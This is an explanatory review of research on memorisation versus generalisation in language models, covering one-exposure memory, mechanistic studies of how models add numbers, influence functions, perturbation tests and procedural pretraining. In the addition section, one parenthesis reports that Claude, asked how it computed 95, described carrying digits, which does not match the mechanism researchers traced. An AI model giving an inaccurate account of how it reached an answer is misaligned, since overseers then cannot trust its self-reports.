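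Even 12 tokens may be an overestimate for pretraining, because the batches were an eighth of the normal size and the researchers had reset the optimiser, which gives the first few batches an unusually large effect. The figure was about five tokens for texts with their tokens in random order. In other experiments, with 20 or 40 exposures, better models memorised longer stretches, and most models memorised ordinary text better than shuffled text. A model that can already predict most of a sentence has less to store, so learning general patterns also makes it easier to memorise particular texts.

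One exposure can have a much larger effect under better conditions. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) further trained 19 pretrained models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. Each studied sentence was then paired with a new one. After one pass, almost all the models had a lower loss on the studied sentence in nearly every pair. They did nearly as well when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one or differed from it by a single synonym. Producing the second half of a sentence from the first was harder, but most models could do it almost perfectly after three passes.

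Orhan's recognition score and the AUC measure nearly the same thing, which is how often a studied text has a lower loss than an unseen one. Orhan's models scored close to 100% after one exposure, but Wei and colleagues' largest model scored 54%. Orhan chose the learning rate and batch size that gave the best memory, and tested the models straight after they studied the sentences. In Wei and colleagues' work, each text shared an update with many others, and the model saw most of the texts long before training ended.

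Orhan also measured how quickly such memories fade. A 6-billion-parameter model was trained on the sentences for three passes, then on news articles. Its recall dropped steeply over the first ten or so updates and then declined slowly, but was still above chance after 100,000. Recognition declined much less. For strings of random words, recall fell to chance after about ten updates, but the model could still tell the studied strings from new ones.

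### What later text does to the trace

Once training moves on to other batches, the text's own term disappears from the formula. The loss on that text then rises if the gradients of later texts oppose its gradient, and falls if they resemble it.

Eichin and colleagues estimated these effects in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared 32 memorised texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and control texts that the models hadn't memorised. At various points in training, they calculated how an update on each text, and on ordinary training data, would change the text's loss. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates on other data tended to raise the loss on the frequent texts but, on average, barely changed the loss on the rare ones. Frequent texts may therefore need repeated exposure to offset the effect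 of training on other data.

On average, later training weakens a model's memory of earlier texts. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted texts appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model hadn't memorised the texts, even those with 256 copies. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout training. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from later in training were easier to detect, and Bergsma and colleagues found that models did best on batches from a late stretch of training.

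Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, reported that language models can sometimes memorise text they seem to have seen only once. They tested, at regular intervals, how well two models could continue complex texts that had apparently occurred only once, early in training. Most of the texts never appeared to be memorised. Among those that did, the continuations did not steadily worsen on average. Some texts seemed to be forgotten, but the model could later continue them again without having trained on them a second time. Even when the model couldn't continue these texts correctly, its loss on them was much lower than on unseen texts, so Duan and colleagues call them latent memories.

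The lack of decline doesn't contradict Orhan's results. For one of the two models, Duan and colleagues' tests were 3,000 updates apart, too far apart to show a drop within the first ten updates. It is harder to explain how a model could still remember a text it saw once, when Wei and colleagues' texts faded from memory even after the model had seen as many as 256 copies. The models may also have trained on other versions of the text. Duan and colleagues counted a text as repeated only if another training example shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, which would miss many variants.

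The examples they print make this seem likely. An automatic reply in Spanish from an Ubuntu help channel and a blog's disclaimer about product claims are both the sort of text that Huang and colleagues classed as templates or variants. The model's later attempts at the Ubuntu reply move towards a different wording of the same notice, as if it had learned that version elsewhere. Some of the latent memories may still be genuine, but showing this would require a comparison with models trained without the texts.

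### Does memorisation come before grammar?

Eichin and colleagues also followed the memorised texts from the start of pretraining. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss fell below that of the control texts within 256 updates for the frequent texts and within about 1,000 for the rare ones. After 10,000 updates, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised texts, almost twice the share for the controls. Its score on BLiMP, the test of grammar, first levelled off at around the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of the memorisation happens while the model is learning basic grammar, or before.

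This can't be the full explanation for the rare texts, because the model would not yet have seen most of them. Pythia trains for 143,000 updates. If a text occurs five times at random points, the model has only about a 3% chance of seeing it within the first 1,000 updates, and about a 30% chance within the first 10,000. The early advantage on rare texts must come mostly from other training data, either because the texts are easier to predict or because the model has already seen something similar. For texts with thousands of copies, early memorisation is much more plausible, because the model could have seen several copies within the first few hundred updates.

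## Are the procedures that language models learn general?

Language models can reproduce very little of the text they saw only once, so memory of particular passages explains only a small part of how well they predict new text. Grammar and common phrases explain much more. But predicting some text requires calculation. To complete "226 − 68 =", a model must either have stored the answer or be able to work it out.

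A language model with 6 billion parameters could easily store every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, so its capacity doesn't tell us whether it has memorised the answers or learned a procedure for addition. There are 10,000 such sums, and their answers take up at most about 76,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model has room for 12 billion bits. To find out what models do, researchers have had to examine the computation itself.

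### A bag of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two of Meta's Llama 3 models without training them further on arithmetic. They used short prompts in which each number was a single token, and analysed only problems the model got right.

Their main method was activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The researchers ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activations with the saved ones. If this makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component matters for the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The later feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then produce the answer there.

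Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, but about 200 per layer were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and found that most followed a simple rule. One neuron in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

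Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165, only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

To test this, they switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. For individual problems, they also switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

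These rules are much more general than a lookup table. A rule for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 different subtractions with numbers up to 1,000, and a model can apply it to any of them without having seen that subtraction before. But the combined rules are not guaranteed to produce the right answer. More neurons applied to the problems the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of applicable rules. On the problems it got wrong, though, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on average.

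Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during pretraining. The rules developed gradually, and at every stage they tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer cut accuracy almost to zero. They found no sign of the change from a table to a rule that occurs in grokking. But they started with the version from update 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier period of memorisation.

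### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" starts with how models represent numbers rather than with individual neurons. GPT-J's activations contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A pattern with a period of 10 is the same for 7, 17 and 27, so it represents the last digit. The activations also have a part that rises roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. Each repeating pattern can be drawn as a circle, and combining a circle with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase where each full turn ends directly above where it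 began.

Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, much as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. On the circle with a period of 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. The circle with a period of 100 narrows the sum to 95 or 195, which can be distinguished by their positions on the straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm.

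They tested whether the models use the helix by patching it in. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activations for that number with those the fitted helix predicts for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. They did the same with other ways of approximating the activations:

| What replaced the activations | Rise in the right answer's score |
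|---|---|
| The real activations for the right number | 8.34 |
| A helix built from nine functions | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the method doesn't work with just any nine functions. At the equals sign, where GPT-J produces the answer, a helix for the sum also fits the activations well. Layers 14 to 18 seem to build this helix from the helices for the two numbers, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

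Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two input numbers and for their sum, but they could not isolate the step that does the addition by combining the angles. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities for adding angles. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use together.

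### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of its last digit. Researchers traced this process by training a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made up of millions of features. Most of the features are inactive at any given time, and many respond to a recognisable pattern. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5.

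The two results fit together neatly. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to narrow the sum to a range such as 88 to 97. There is no need to carry a digit, because the estimate already settles the tens. (When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the 1.)

Interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The substitute also doesn't reproduce the original layers perfectly, so it can miss part of what the model does.

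The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is a small lookup table, like the addition table that children learn by heart. A network needs something like it because a feature that only adds up one contribution from each number, and responds if the total is above zero, can't pick out just the sums that make 5. Suppose such a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because they use the same four contributions. At least one of those other totals must therefore be above zero, so the feature also responds to a sum that isn't 5. A feature that recognises every way of making 5, and nothing else, needs intermediate features for particular combinations, so a general procedure can include memorised entries.

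The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. It responds in a table of astronomical observations, where each observation's end time depends on its starting minute and usual length. It also responds in academic citations, such as one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps the model predict the publication year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

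### How far the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one. Both groups analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their choice of models can't explain the difference.

The two accounts differ largely because they describe the same computation at different points. The helix describes the information that passes between layers, and the heuristics describe the neurons that act on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that they could approximate the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with a straight line and waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real values with these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance. A neuron whose wave peaks at sums ending in 5 would count as a last-digit heuristic under Nikankin and colleagues' scheme. The match is incomplete, however, because Claude has features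 for sums that start with particular digits, which such waves do not describe well.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "algorithm". Asking which inputs the mechanism can handle is more informative. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so it doesn't place all numbers on one continuous helix. Combining an estimate with a last digit also becomes harder as numbers get longer. To narrow a ten-digit sum to ten candidates, the first nine digits of the estimate have to be almost exactly right. Column addition avoids this by handling one digit and one carry at a time.

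Both studies tested only single-token answers that the model gave immediately, without written working. They also tested sums regardless of whether the training text contained them. Within those limits, they give good evidence that pretraining produces procedures that cover many sums at once, but they don't show that the models have learned a procedure for adding numbers of any length.

### Tracing answers to documents

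Another approach is to ask which training documents influence an answer. If a model retrieves the answer, documents containing it should have the most influence, whereas if the model applies a procedure, documents that demonstrate the procedure should influence its answers to many questions of the same kind.

For large models, researchers estimate this with influence functions, which compare the gradients of two examples and adjust the comparison for the rest of the training data:

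influence ≈ q · H⁻¹d,

where q is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer, d is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters firmly in place and one document can move them very little, so H⁻¹ reduces its influence. An influence of 1 means that the document raised the logarithm of the answer's probability by about 1.

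Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line between two points, solving simple equations, and doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

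They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Some of the documents that answered factual questions were in Spanish or Portuguese, so the models had apparently carried facts from one language to another.

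The documents that most influenced answers to slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each slope question included at least one that gave the method as code or a formula. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, as did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

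The correlation between questions is stronger evidence than the absence of answers from the highly ranked documents. For arithmetic, the sample contained answers to many individual steps, but these were very common facts. If thousands of documents state that 3 × 7 = 21, each has little influence even if the model has memorised the product, as with the flight advertisements in C4. For slopes and equations, a search of part of the sample found very few of the answers, and documents that aren't in the sample can't rank highly.

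The influence estimates are also approximate. H is far too large to compute for models of this size, so Ruis and colleagues treated the layers as independent and considered only the feed-forward layers. They also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random documents. This supports the rankings, but the test was on a much smaller scale than pretraining.

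Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models rely on rare documents that the study's sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the highly ranked documents were so clearly relevant. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents to multiply small numbers.

### Do answers follow the frequency of phrases?

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used counts from the whole training corpus rather than a sample. They took pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often both occurred in the same document. They used these counts to estimate the probability of each answer phrase, as an n-gram model does. They then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that Pythia models assigned to the same answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings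 are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The correlation exceeded 0.35 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and rose with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and fell with model size. The correlation was not significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In translation, larger models also produced more pairs of phrases that had never occurred together in a training document.

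Wang and colleagues call the correlation "distributional memorization", but it isn't memorisation in the sense of storing particular examples. A model that has learned how often facts come up should give common ones higher probabilities, so its predictions will follow the counts. The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that a model is reasoning either. The Pythia models got less than 5% of the GSM8K problems right, so their answers seldom came from a working method.

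The trivia result is more convincing, and it agrees with Ruis and colleagues' finding that factual answers depend on documents that contain them. The models could translate to some extent, and did better in languages with more related phrase pairs in the corpus. Common phrases may help a model learn to translate without determining which words it produces.

Wang and colleagues tried to use the difference by having another model rewrite the instructions before each question. Pythia-12B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 28.7% when the instructions used phrases common in the corpus and 23.2% when they used uncommon ones. On GSM8K the figures were 2.7% and 2.8%, too close to draw a conclusion from.

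### Changing the question slightly

Researchers can test how a model responds to small changes in a prompt even when nobody outside the company knows what it trained on. Someone who has memorised a poem may get stuck if somebody misquotes the first line, but people can usually follow an argument they understand when it is reworded.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to eight models that write and analyse code. They altered each prompt in progressively larger steps, keeping the changes small enough for a person to ignore, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. The drop was below 0.3 when models summarised code, but between 0.4 and 0.7 when they wrote tests for a program. It also varied between models, reaching 0.8 for StarCoder on a set of programming problems, APPS, but staying below 0.4 for QwenCoder on most tests.

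Researchers have long suspected that models train on Defects4J, a public collection of software bugs. Surprisingly, the models were less sensitive to changes in it than to changes in other tests of program repair. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise from such data.

However, a model can score low because it already fails on the original prompt and has little performance to lose, or because it trained on many reworded versions of the problem and can cope with one more. Djiré and colleagues point out that a high score is also ambiguous, since a model may depend on the exact prompt only because it understands the problem poorly. The test is therefore better at finding fragile behaviour than at finding its cause.

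### Teaching procedures before facts

Researchers can change a model's training data and observe the effect, instead of inferring what pretraining has taught it. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on sequences generated by simple programs before training them on anything else. One program produced strings of correctly nested brackets. Others copied a list, sorted it or removed its duplicates, and another ran a cellular automaton. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so a model can learn from them only how to carry out the procedures.

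Jiang and colleagues first experimented with two-layer models. After the initial training, they fine-tuned the models on tasks such as context recall, in which a model receives 30 pairs of items followed by the first item of one pair, and has to give the second. Accuracy was about 10% without the initial training and 98% after initial training on nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the one that opened it, which may be why this training helps with looking up earlier items.

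The benefit depended on the structure of the sequences. It disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each sequence, or when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. This first phase of training must have taught the models something specific, unlike the first phase in Liu and colleagues' parity experiments, which used random labels.

Different procedures also left useful traces in different parts of the network. Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers from the first phase and reset the rest. They also built one model from the attention layers of a network that had learned to remove duplicates and the feed-forward layers of a network that had learned the cellular automaton. These are the accuracies after fine-tuning on each task:

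| Weights kept from the first phase | Context recall | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Removing duplicates, all layers | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Removing duplicates, attention only | 89% | 81% | 54% | 98% |
| Cellular automaton, all layers | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Attention from the first, feed-forward from the second | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% |

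Learning to remove duplicates taught the attention layers something general, but what the feed-forward layers learned interfered with other tasks. A model can therefore learn a useful procedure and fail to apply it elsewhere because of what the rest of the network has learned. On reversed addition, even the attention layers alone hurt performance.

Larger models also benefited from this kind of training before they trained on ordinary text. A model first trained on 2.1 million tokens generated by one of these programs needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss as a model trained on 655 million tokens of web text alone. The figure was 67% for documented code and 86% for mathematical exercises, although the mathematics required about 10 million generated tokens. The gains persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens of training text. Developers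 train their largest models on far more text, and the initial training could help less when the training that follows is longer.

Web text gives models many chances to learn how to look back through a passage or keep track of nested clauses. But adding less than 1% extra data with a clearer structure helped the models learn from web text sooner. Fresh text evidently doesn't teach these skills as quickly as it could, and choosing examples that make a procedure easy to learn can help even when repetition isn't a problem.

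### Proofs that nobody had written before

The clearest cases of models going beyond their training text are proofs of open problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that month that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

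Nobody had written a proof before, so Claude can't have recited this one or drawn on a paraphrase or translation in its training data, as it might have on an ordinary benchmark. The proof may still rely on many remembered theorems and techniques, as a mathematician's does, but the achievement lies in choosing and combining them.

It is much harder to say how much of this ability came from pretraining on text that seldom repeats. Claude had further training after pretraining, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, according to Alpöge's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof checker also lets a system make many attempts and discard those with a faulty step, so a procedure that usually fails may still find a correct proof. GPT-J, by contrast, had to add 36 and 59 in one pass with nothing to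 catch its mistakes.

To isolate the effect of fresh text, researchers would need to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text that never repeats and one on a smaller corpus repeated several times. They would then need to give both models the same later training and tools, and compare them on problems with no close counterpart in either corpus.
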